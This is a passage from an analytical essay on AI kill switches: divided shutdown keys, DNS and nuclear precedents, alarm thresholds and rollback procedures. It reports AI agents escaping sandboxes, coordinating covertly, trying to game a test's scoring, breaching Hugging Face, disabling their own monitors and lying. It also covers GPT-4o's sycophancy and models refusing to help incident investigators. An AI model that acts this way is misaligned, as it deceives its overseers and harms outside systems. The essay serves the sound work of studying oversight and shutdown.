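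There is reason to require more people to approve a restart than a shutdown. The emergency has paused, so the key holders have time to read the logs. Waiting another day only means another day without service, while a wrong restart may do irreversible harm. In *Guillotine* (2025), a design for isolating dangerous models, three of seven administrators can tighten the isolation, but five must agree to loosen it.

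These thresholds also prevent two separate factions from giving contradictory orders. Five and three make eight, so any group of five and any group of three drawn from seven people must share at least one member. With a one-person stop key, however, one holder can order a stop while the others vote to continue. The rules must then give the stop priority until a quorum votes to restart, and provide a way to take the stop key from a holder who keeps using it in bad faith.

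### When holders fail together

These calculations assume that key-holders are independent, but real key-holders share telephone networks, login software, public holidays and courts. If there is a 1% chance of an event that makes all five unreachable at once, the chance of failing to form a 3-of-5 quorum roughly doubles, from 0.86% to 1.85%. A 1% chance of an attack that captures all five raises the chance of compromise nearly tenfold, from 0.12% to 1.1%. Adding more holders exposed to the same events cannot bring either figure below 1%.

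Failures are also correlated over time. A holder who is on a long flight at noon is still on it at one o'clock, so with hourly renewals, outages would happen less often than every five days but last longer.

No AI laboratory is publicly known to use divided keys for shutdown, so how such a scheme would work for AI is mostly guesswork. According to The Indian Express' *AI kill switch* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC that most laboratories have ways to shut their systems down, but these need not involve divided keys. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a related idea, requiring several parties to approve a training run cryptographically, but says it has no prototype and lists what to do when a signatory does not respond as an open question. The nearest working examples protect internet addresses and nuclear weapons.

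### The internet's root key

The domain name system translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. Computers use digital signatures to check that the answers are genuine, and trust in those signatures depends on a single key for the system's root zone. An affiliate of ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, operates this key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven outside officers to activate the hardware that holds it. The officers must come from separate organisations with no ties to ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. Recovering the key that protects the backups takes five of seven shares. The policy also publishes the PIN for the officers' smartcards, which is 11223344 on every card, so the security evidently depends on who has the cards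 and where they are.

Under the three-of-seven rule, five officers would have to refuse before the root key stopped working. This suits a system that everybody wants to keep running but is a poor model for a kill switch. A refusal would also be slow to take effect. The officers normally meet four times a year in a filmed ceremony to produce three months of signatures, each valid for at most 21 days. Software can release these on schedule without the officers, so a mass refusal would have no effect until the stock ran out.

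In 2020 the system had two failures in three months. On 11 February, the day before a ceremony, a safe would not open, and drilling through its lock took about 20 hours over two days. This account is by Kim Davies, who heads the service, and appears in Kühne's *Managing the Trust Anchor of the DNS against Adversity*. Then the pandemic affected the officers all at once. On 31 March, Davies wrote in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* (2020) that some had withdrawn because of personal circumstances, employers' rules or a lack of flights, and that the operator no longer had high confidence of reaching a quorum.

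ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) reports that three of the seven officers for the site in Culpeper, Virginia, lived in the United States, and only two of those three could attend on the planned date. Without a successful ceremony, signature checks would have started failing in July. The board approved a series of options, starting with an ordinary ceremony, then one with only the officers in the United States, then one with only local staff. The last resort was to stop signing the root zone, at a high risk of widespread outages.

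The operator chose to hold the ceremony with staff. Four officers handed their credentials to employees near Los Angeles, and on 23 April seven people in the room produced nine months of signatures while the officers watched remotely. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* says that spreading the officers around the world lowers the risk in normal times but made this ceremony harder. Although the credentials went to different employees, they all worked for the same organisation, which now held more than the three credentials it needed. The outside officers therefore had no veto that day, though they had agreed to this and the ceremony was filmed.

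The officers' consent is not strictly necessary. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) lets the operator drill open their safe deposit boxes if they are unavailable and the signatures are about to expire. It makes no separate provision for officers who refuse. An AI developer with the same emergency rule could overcome a refusal by declaring the key holders unavailable, so a kill switch should keep the model off whenever there is no quorum. The developer would have to accept that a pandemic or a jammed safe might keep the model off for weeks.

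### Locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed or launched until someone enters a code. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites these links as a precedent for giving several parties control of an AI training run, and describes them as requiring more than one authorised person. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, however, defines the link only as a code lock. The requirement that at least two qualified people be present comes from a separate procedure, the two-person rule. Only the President can authorise the weapons' use. The nuclear precedent therefore divides the execution of an order but not the authority to give it, which is close to the opposite of what a threshold scheme for AI would do.

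The early history bears more directly on who should hold the code. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered the locks for all American nuclear weapons in NATO commands, in the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962). An attached memo by Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, gave four possible aims, each technically harder than the one before:

1. to stop a single deranged individual;
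2. to meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. to prevent unauthorised use by American or allied troops in a crisis or in combat;
4. to keep a weapon useless to a group or foreign power that had seized it by force.

Wiesner thought the available locks would probably stop a lone individual. Achieving the last aim would require weapons that destroyed themselves when someone tampered with them. Encrypted weights need protection against a similar range of opponents.

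Wiesner also noted that commanders could keep the code at any level of command. If necessary, they could give it to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would restore the readiness and control that existed before the locks. AI companies will face the same temptation. Five key-holders who are tired of calls at night could all delegate their shares to the same duty engineer, who could then act alone even though the scheme formally requires three of the five to agree.

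Code locks prevent a weapon from being activated, while disabling one takes a separate command disablement system, which the Defense Department says a person must trigger by hand and only some weapons have. The department needs a weapon to always work when the President orders its use and never to work otherwise. In the Minuteman missile force, a launch takes votes from two crews, so one crew cannot launch alone. Wiese's *The myth of the big red button* explains that several launch centres can also override one that tries to block an authorised launch. The designers chose this arrangement because they considered a failure to launch intolerable. A developer that considers an hour without its model tolerable can instead let one keyholder stop the model alone.

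### Comparing the candidates

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests that a national regulator, a treaty organisation or a consortium of safety evaluators could hold the key that releases a trained model. Company officers, the board and the cloud provider are also plausible holders. The speeds below are rough judgements that apply only if each holder has prepared for the job.

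| Holder | Speed | Competence | Incentives | Coercion or capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company officers | Minutes | Best knowledge of the model | Lose revenue and standing from a stop | Employer can overrule or dismiss them |
| Board | Hours to days | Relies on what managers report | Answers for the company's survival and profits | Investors and staff can force directors out |
| Cloud provider | Minutes | Knows the machines better than the model | Earns money while the model runs | Often an investor in the developer |
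| Independent body | Hours, or less with staff on call | Good if it has access to the logs | No sales to lose, but needs funding | Developer may control its access and income |
| Regulator | Hours to days | Varies widely | Blamed more for a disaster than for lost sales | Political pressure and industry lobbying |
| Foreign government | Days | Varies, and may lack access | Protects its own public, or hobbles a rival | Hard for the developer's own government to coerce |

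Officers and cloud engineers are the natural holders of a stop key because they are awake, close to the system and quick, but they are poor candidates to be the only holders. *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (Világgazdaság, 2026), a Hungarian report on the American bills, describes the dilemma well. If developers control the switch, the final safeguard belongs to companies racing each other to build stronger models, while a government that controls it gains a serious power to interfere in private companies' systems.

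Boards can fail as a check on management. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 but had to take him back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted for the dismissal left. A director holding a key share would remember that when deciding whether to oppose management. Independent evaluators can be too close to the people they check. The security researcher Gary McGraw, in an interview that The Indian Express cites, compared evaluators placed inside AI companies to cult members reporting on their own cult. The comparison fits an evaluator whose next contract depends on the developer, but it seems unfair to one with secure funding and an office elsewhere.

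If the law lets officials order a stop, a regulator has power over the model even without a key share. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises an argument by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein that the United States already has enormous power over frontier AI and no coherent framework for when to use it. If the regulator held one share of five, it would at least have to persuade two other holders to refuse before it could stop the model that way. But the same government may be able to compel every holder in its territory. Splitting the key among five American institutions would therefore help against theft, but it might protect against the US government no better than a single holder would.

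This is the main reason to include a foreign government, and the objections to including one are mostly political. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that every party with a veto could gain enormous power over technical progress. Remote control over other countries' chips raises the same fear, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* expects many states to find a single controller unacceptable. Requiring several governments to agree would spread the power, but nobody has designed such an arrangement in detail. Some governments may also not want to hold a key. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reported in September that Britain had rejected calls for an AI kill switch.

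Outside key holders also need to know what the model did before they approve a restart, even at short notice. The logs that show this may contain users' private data or the developer's trade secrets. A holder who can't see the logs has to rely on the developer's account, so that holder's approval provides almost no independent check.

The holders' interests matter more than the number of shares. Suppose a developer gives one share each to a company officer, a director, its cloud provider, an independent evaluator and a regulator, and sets the threshold at three. The officer, the director and the cloud provider all have a financial interest in keeping the model running, and together they form a quorum, so the evaluator and the regulator could not stop it even if both refused. Raising the threshold to four would let those two stop it by refusing together. If each holder is available 90% of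 the time, at least four of the five would be available only about 92% of the time, so roughly one request in twelve would have to wait. With automatic renewals, that delay would mostly affect restarts, where it does the least harm.

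## Detecting an emergency and deciding to stop

Key-holders and duty engineers can stop a model only after someone tells them that something is wrong. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI took weeks to notice the problem and decide to stop them. Its staff saw the first warning in late May but began stopping the agents only on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had locked the agents out.

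### What raises the alarm

Much of the monitoring is automatic. Ordinary security tools look for signs of hacking, such as an odd burst of requests for credentials, and work the same way whether a person or a model is responsible. Developers have added monitors that examine the model itself. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes several layers at OpenAI. Probes look for suspicious patterns in the model's internal activity. Reviewer models then check its tool use and its chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it acts. Investigative agents can read the whole transcript and decide whether to alert a person.

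Dangerous behaviour is rare, so a single layer of monitoring would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that one agent session in a million is dangerous, and that a monitor catches 90% of dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Over a million sessions, it would raise an average of about 1,000 false alarms and 0.9 real ones, so only about 0.09% of alarms would be real. If a second layer keeps 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, about ten false alarms and 0.81 real ones remain, and the share that are real rises to about 7.5%. However, the second layer also reduces the share of dangerous sessions caught from 90% to 81%.

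Real monitors can do much worse than that. Axios reported that half of 40 simulated attacks escaped Anthropic's monitoring in all ten trials. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two OpenAI agents that weakened or removed monitoring during coding jobs in October.

Staff and outsiders also raise alarms, but an outsider may not know which developer to contact. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it knew that AI agents were responsible but not whose model they ran on.

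Some incidents come to light only when a developer goes back through its logs, by which time the agent may have finished its work weeks earlier and a kill switch is little use. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent looking for figures on public spending on medicines got into an Australian government health portal without permission. OpenAI discovered the breach 54 days later, on 11 August, and took another 30 days to tell the government, on 10 September, according to Mediafax's Romanian report *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) recounts that Anthropic also found evidence that its models had breached real systems during tests, but only after OpenAI had disclosed its own incident.

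Once an alarm goes off, it has to reach someone with the authority to stop the model, and that person has to judge whether the event is an emergency. In October, three US agencies defined a control incident as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's own controls, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*. The definition does not require harm to anyone outside the operator. By that standard, OpenAI had an incident by 26 June, when agents made themselves administrators of an internal server, 15 days before the break-in at Hugging Face.

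### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to break into software. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on those 198 discovered that they could leave notes for one another on an internal server that supplied software packages, and they also used that server to reach the internet.

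Two people from the evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. They had already worked out how to produce the answers by cheating, but believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject the answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have submitted the answers they had.

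*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's timeline of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The only customer content the agents reached was five datasets apparently connected with hacking tests. They got much further into Hugging Face's own systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers and downloaded four private code repositories.

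OpenAI had several chances to stop them:

| Date (2026) | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access | The news does not reach the leaders who later handle the July outage |
| 27 June | A security tool detects a port sweep, a search for open network connections | On-call staff trace it to ExploitGym and advise that the test need not stop |
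| 5 July | The package server has failed under the agents' traffic | Staff find the takeover and rebuild the server; tests resume on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an attack by unidentified AI agents | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | A security tool flags unusual use of internal credentials | Staff begin stopping the test five and a half hours later |

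Detection worked on 27 June. The responders traced the alert to the right test and saw that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into the network, but they decided to let the test run. OpenAI does not explain why, but agents told to hack something will set off hacking alarms, and staff might have taken this one for normal. On 5 July the responders found that agents had taken over the server, but the leaders in charge did not grasp the importance of the message board. Rebuilding the server erased the board, but the agents had a new one the day after testing resumed.

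The agents first stole data from a Hugging Face production machine at 04:38 UTC on 11 July. Hugging Face had cut them off by the afternoon of 13 July, less than 58 hours later, while OpenAI began stopping them eight and a half days after that first theft.

Hugging Face was also slow to respond. Several of its security tools had picked up signs of the intrusion, but nothing combined them or raised their priority in time, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. The attackers also did much of their work over a weekend. The company says it has since changed its alerting so that serious alerts page someone within minutes on any day. The investigation was also held up when the commercial models used to analyse the attack refused to process the attackers' commands, because the models' safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging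 Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run itself, and recommends having such a model ready before an incident.

The sharpest drop in attack activity may not have resulted from anyone deciding to stop the attack. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR's analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR thinks some external process probably killed them, but does not know what it was. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's response, so the account of who knew what inside the company comes from OpenAI itself.

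Agents continued working inside OpenAI's network until 19 July. An alert came at 12:03 UTC that day, and staff began stopping the test at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a cloud store and took full control of one of OpenAI's machines. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found among the agents' files. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attackers had used them. From this reply, OpenAI realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. They had been in contact three days earlier, when OpenAI thought it might be one of the victims.

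### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026) concedes that some early signals should have led to a faster response. The company now monitors the chain of thought in all training and testing where its more capable models use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor detects something worrying. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and whoever answers is allowed to end the experiment. If they can't rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

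Under the new rule, a test stops unless someone can show that the alarm is false, whereas in June someone had to make a case for stopping it. OpenAI is also building a system that would end a test if nobody answers the page, and it is clarifying who may pause an activity and who may approve a restart. It says it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a fully autonomous shutdown.

OpenAI says its expanded monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Business Today reports that when the company later replayed the recorded activity through the system, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI had refined its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the replay was not a fully independent test. An alert also does not stop agents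 by itself, and staff had received one in June too.

OpenAI's procedures worked less well on 20 September, when an agent in training reached a public chatbot through a gap in the network restrictions. The monitor flagged it after about 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, but the run stopped only after about two and a half hours, according to Mediafax. If the 30-minute rule had applied, the run should have paused within about 50 minutes of the escape. The rule may not have applied, because the system rated some escapes of this kind as less severe than OpenAI expected. In some cases, reviewers concluded that an agent had not escaped because it had failed to find what it was looking for. OpenAI revised its procedures again and suspended training of its most advanced models.

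Better monitors would have saved at most 15 minutes in September, because detection took only a tenth of the total time. An automatic trigger could have saved most of the rest, because it can act within seconds, without anyone having to reach a manager on a Sunday. But it would also cause a pause on every false alarm that crossed its threshold, and whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a pause does.

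### How sure to be before pausing

The rule for using a stop key also works for a pause, with hourly figures in place of totals. Let c be the cost of an hour's outage and h the harm the model does in an hour if the alarm is real, with p again the chance that it is real. This version counts the cost of the outage even when the alarm is real, so pausing is the cheaper choice when ph > c, which gives the rule

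p > c/h

If an outage costs $2 million an hour and a real emergency does $200 million of harm an hour (invented figures), responders should pause whenever they think there is more than a 1% chance that the alarm is real.

The length of the investigation doesn't affect the decision, since doubling it doubles both the expected harm and the loss from the outage. That holds only while the hourly figures stay steady. Customers may cope with a one-hour outage but not a ten-hour one, and much of the harm may come in a single moment, for example when an agent copies the weights to an outside server. For such a danger, h should be the harm expected in the next hour.

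OpenAI's rule lets the activity continue during the responders' 30-minute window. If p is 5%, waiting 30 minutes would cost $5 million in expected harm, while pausing at once would cost $1 million, so the responders would do better to pause first and investigate afterwards. If p is 0.5%, the expected harm from waiting falls to $500,000, which is less than the $1 million cost of pausing, so waiting is reasonable.

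An internal test has no customers, so pausing it is cheap. If a halted test wastes $20,000 an hour and the possible harm is still $200 million, the threshold falls to 0.01%. On those figures, the on-call staff should have stopped ExploitGym on 27 June without hesitation. But they may have believed that the sandboxes would hold. Their estimate of h would then have been close to zero, and under the same rule they should have let the test continue. The rule's weakness is that it relies on an estimate of harm from people who have usually just been surprised, and an alarm about agents getting around their controls is itself a reason to stop relying on those controls.

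### False alarms, customers and rivals

At a threshold of 1%, as many as 99 pauses in 100 may be unnecessary. A hundred half-hour pauses would cost $100 million, and the one justified pause would prevent $100 million of harm, so the policy would just break even. It would also be hard to sustain, because after thirty false alarms responders take the next one less seriously, and someone will want to make the monitor less sensitive. Customers also leave, and if each half-hour pause costs another $3 million in lost business, the threshold rises from 1% to 4%.

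Some customers can't wait half an hour. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that suddenly losing a model could disrupt workflows overnight, and that a switch triggered too aggressively could itself cause economic harm. Smaller companies may be worse off because they are more likely to depend on a single model. If dependent businesses raise the cost of an outage to $20 million an hour, the threshold becomes 10%. Money is a poor measure of the harm to hospitals. An outage in a system that helps staff prioritise emergency patients could injure people, and that harm should be weighed against stopping, along with the lost revenue, however little the hospital pays for the system.

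Customers can reduce the cost of an outage by listing where they use each model and keeping an alternative ready for their most important work. ITPro also suggests avoiding dependence on one supplier, which lowers the cost in the same way. If a fallback cuts the cost from $20 million to $5 million an hour, the threshold for stopping drops from 10% to 2.5%, which makes it easier for a developer to act on a weak suspicion.

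A narrower pause is justified at an even lower probability. Suspending one customer's agent might cost $10,000 an hour, and would be worth doing at a probability of 0.01% even if it prevented only half of the harm. But often the customer has to suspend the agent, and many can't. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, cited by ITPro, 79% of organisations had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. When customers can't stop their own agents, the developer is more likely to have to cut off all customers.

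The rule also assumes that whoever decides cares equally about both costs. A developer pays for the whole outage but only part of the harm. Suppose that lawsuits and lost reputation would make it bear a tenth of the harm, or $20 million an hour, and that an outage would send another $2 million an hour of business to its rivals. Counting only its own losses, it would pause when p exceeded 4/20, or 20%. If p were between 1% and 20%, it would keep running the model even though the public would be better off with an hour's pause. This example fits what RAND's Michael Vermeer told Hall, that incentives are not aligned to use a kill switch even where one is trivial to build.

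OpenAI's behaviour since July is some evidence against Vermeer. It paused training for two weeks on models meant for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, at what it calls significant cost. But it did this after the break-in became public, and the pause affected future products rather than a service people were paying for. I think Vermeer is probably right about how a company would act on a 2% suspicion that nobody outside knows about.

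### Pausing by default

The best argument for a default is that it settles the question before anyone is under pressure. Mark Nitzberg pointed out to Hall that people may have to decide before they have all the information. If a model is stopped only when someone is certain it should be, it keeps running whenever people are unsure. With a standing order to pause, a junior engineer can stop the model without having to justify the lost revenue, and a manager who wants to restart it has to produce evidence that it is safe.

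The objection to stopping by default is that it would shut down a hospital's model as readily as a test rig, and that managers who had to reverse it every week would soon disable it. That is a reason to set different defaults for different settings. An internal test can stop automatically at the first severe alert. In a live service, software could suspend the suspicious account at once and give a person a few minutes to decide whether to pause the whole model. If the person didn't decide in time, the model would pause. The September incident suggests that software should also enforce the deadline.

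If customers' work can't stop, the automatic step could move them to an older model instead of cutting them off, provided the developer has kept one ready to run.

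## Stopping a hosted model or returning to an earlier version

After a decision to stop a model, staff have to carry it out and check that it worked. The developer of a hosted model can do most of this from its own systems. Instead of switching the model off, it can restrict some users or functions, or replace the model with an earlier version so that customers still have something to use.

### Measures short of a shutdown

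The idea of a graduated response to a dangerous model comes largely from O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, who adapted it from the way security teams handle computer break-ins. They sort the options into five groups:

| Measure | Examples | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block a suspect account, or admit only customers on an approved list | The blocked users |
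| Limit frequency | Cap the number of prompts or tool calls per hour | Heavy users and fast agents |
| Limit capabilities | Filter outputs, shorten the text the model can take in, end customers' own fine-tuning | Everyone who uses that function |
| Limit uses | Ban high-stakes applications, withdraw tools such as web browsing | Certain applications |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model, cut its power, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review | Everyone |

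A developer can combine these measures. For example, if someone used a model to design a dangerous pathogen, O'Brien and colleagues propose that the developer keep the model available only to an approved list of safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous generation until it fixes the problem.

An approved list leaves the suspect model running for the customers on it. In one of the paper's invented scenarios, a company considers keeping its model available to trusted customers, but withdraws it from them too because attackers could break into their accounts. In another, an automatic limit cuts off all but essential users, who find that about 15% of their requests still return answers unrelated to the question. The model is hijacking their requests to gain computing power. Moving essential users to a sound earlier version avoids this problem because the suspect version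 can then be shut down completely.

Withdrawing a model gets harder as customers build on it. O'Brien and colleagues point out that Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its language model Galactica after three days, before many businesses depended on either.

Developers have since adopted parts of the list. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found conditions for halting deployment in nine of twelve companies' published policies. Many of these commitments are to hold back a model that lacks adequate safeguards, which is easier than withdrawing one that people already use. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, the company would also withdraw a deployed model and replace it with a less capable one if it could not put the required safeguards, or adequate temporary ones, in place.

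OpenAI paused access to a model that its own staff were using after the model failed in ways the company's tests had not covered, according to its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company built new tests from those failures, added monitoring of whole runs, and then restored limited access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company has also held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards.

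### Cutting off the model's output

OpenAI can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to *Control Room*, its November 2026 post about a system of that name.

Each research job receives an identifying number when it starts and sends that number with every request for output. The inference engine, the software that runs the model, then checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. To stop a job, a researcher or a monitoring system marks it as terminated, and the engines reject its later requests. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the job's own program may keep running, but it can't get any more output through the controlled engines. Because the stop applies to the job number, it would presumably miss an agent that had obtained another job's number.

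*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI put the check in the inference engine because researchers' code is scattered and changes often, while inference runs through a few uniform paths. The 35-second delay comes from caching, in which an engine stores an approval and reuses it for a while instead of checking again. If a job sends one engine 20 requests a second and the engine stores each approval for 35 seconds, it checks once instead of 700 times. But a job that staff stop just after an approval can continue for the full 35 seconds. Key leases involve the same trade-off over longer periods.

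If Control Room breaks down or an attacker disables it, the engines reject every request until it is running again, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*. This rule suits research, where an outage mostly delays work. In a public service, it would turn any fault in the checking system into an outage for every customer.

Control Room does not cover ChatGPT or the API. Raj reports that OpenAI's public service is more centralised and already has tools for taking a model down, but does not say how long they take. Such tools also need to work when other systems fail. In December 2024, a new monitoring service at OpenAI overloaded the control plane, the software that manages programs across a cluster of servers. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Says Deployment of Telemetry Service Caused 3-Hour Outage* reports that OpenAI identified the cause within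 minutes, yet its services were down or degraded from 3:16 to 7:38 p.m. Engineers normally start and stop programs through the control plane, so a kill switch that depends on it could fail in the same outage.

### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, is a well-documented rollback of a major public model. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company gave the dates in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025):

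| Date (2025) | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | After two days of monitoring, the problem is clear; late that night OpenAI changes the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins a full return to the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |

The episode lasted about five days from the start of the release to the end of the rollback, and detection took about three of them. Even an instant rollback on Monday would have come four days after the first users received the update.

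The system prompt is a set of instructions that the model receives before each conversation. Changing it is quick because the same weights stay in memory, and OpenAI changed it to reduce the harm while preparing the rollback. This was sensible for a fault in the model's manner, but it would be a poor way to contain a model that might ignore its instructions.

OpenAI says it took 24 hours over the rollback to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. The release had taken about as long. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the rollback. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) dates that account to late on 29 April. OpenAI presumably replaced copies of the model gradually, in which case the faulty version kept answering some users for much of Monday. Nobody was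 treating the problem as an emergency, so the case is weak evidence of how quickly OpenAI could withdraw a dangerous model.

### Rolling back step by step

The procedure is much the same whether a company decides on a withdrawal or a government orders one, as the US government did with two Claude models in June 2026. It has seven steps:

1. Before any incident, keep an earlier version loaded on some chips, or at least stored close to them, and test it regularly.
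2. Make the inference engines refuse requests for the withdrawn version, and have the routers send new requests to the earlier one.
3. End running sessions or let them finish.
4. Revoke the credentials of agents that use the withdrawn version.
5. Stop any programs that those agents left running.
6. Have cloud partners withdraw their copies too.
7. Measure whether any requests still reach the withdrawn version.

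Staff can work on steps 2 to 6 at the same time. In step 3, if the fault is harmless, the developer can let running requests finish, which engineers call draining. Requests on the platform that Nixon and colleagues studied took no more than tens of seconds, so draining ordinary chats should take about a minute. If the version is dangerous, the developer should cut off each answer at the next token.

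Agent sessions need more care because they can last for hours. If the developer moves a session to the earlier version mid-task, that version receives the transcript so far, including any plan the withdrawn version wrote, and may continue following that plan. It is safer to end a suspect session and have the customer start again from a clean state.

Revoking credentials is simplest when each agent has its own. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Brian Trzupek of the security company DigiCert advises businesses to list their agents, give each workload an identity and limit what it can reach. Jim Sherlock of ProCircular, another security company, would keep that identity separate from that of the person who launched the agent. Otherwise, a business may have to lock out an employee to lock out the agent.

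Revocation may also take time. Many services issue temporary passes that other systems accept until they expire, without checking whether they have been revoked. If the passes last an hour, an agent can keep its access for up to an hour after the order. A developer that wants to cut off access within ten minutes therefore has to issue ten-minute passes beforehand. It also has to consider credentials that agents found. After the July incident, a safe response would have been to replace all 956 secrets that OpenAI's agents had read, including any they had not used.

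The programs in step 5 may not need the model. For example, an agent could have set a script to run every hour, and the script would continue after the model stopped. Restoring the affected machines from a clean copy is more reliable than hunting for such programs. Gulf News' *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has already sent a payment instruction. The business then has to find out whether the payment is pending or complete, and whether it can still be stopped. The same article cites August guidance from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that emergency controls may need to restrict network access and cut the links between agents and the machines running their models.

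Cloud partners may be the slowest to act because they have their own procedures for changes. Anthropic's September 2025 fix reached Amazon's cloud two days after it reached Anthropic's own platform. A partner with a prepared command and someone on duty could withdraw a model much faster. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that developers write such measures into contracts. They also suggest exempting emergencies from uptime commitments, which might otherwise push a developer to bring back a dangerous model.

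For the last step, the developer should count requests at the servers that run the model, since a router's settings show only where requests are supposed to go. It can also send test requests by every route and see which version answers. If a fraction f of requests still reaches the withdrawn version, the chance that n random tests all miss it is (1 − f)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of catching the leak, the developer needs

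n ≈ 3/f

tests, or about 3,000 to catch a leak of one request in 1,000. These tests cannot find a copy that is loaded but receives no requests. To find one, the developer has to compare its list of running instances with what is actually in the chips' memory.

### What sets the speed

A developer can stop a model before a replacement is ready, but customers then have no service until it is. To avoid any interruption, the developer has to replace copies gradually, which leaves the withdrawn version running in the meantime. If that version is dangerous, the developer should stop every copy first and accept the interruption.

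Spare chips can shorten the gap. To stop every copy at once with no gap, the developer would need a second full set of chips with the earlier version already loaded, which would roughly double its hardware costs. A spare set one-tenth that size would be enough to serve essential customers. Everyone else would have to wait for the earlier version to be loaded onto the chips freed when the withdrawn version stops.

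Those chips then have to load the earlier version. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service runs 1,000 copies of a one-terabyte model, and that its central storage can send out 500 gigabytes a second in total. Loading every copy takes

1,000 × 1,000 GB ÷ 500 GB/s = 2,000 s

or about 33 minutes. If each server already had the file on its own disk and could read it at 10 gigabytes a second, loading would take 100 seconds. Disk space costs far less than AI chips, so storing the earlier version on every server looks like a cheap way to recover faster.

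Empty caches can slow the service further once the model has loaded. A server normally caches its computations for the earlier part of a conversation, but another version of the model can't use them. If an agent's session contains 100,000 tokens and the next call adds 1,000, the server normally processes only the 1,000 new tokens, but on the first call after the switch it has to process all 101,000. If all the sessions resumed at once, requests would time out, customers' software would resend them, and the load would grow, so the developer should readmit customers in groups.

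### When the earlier version is no safer

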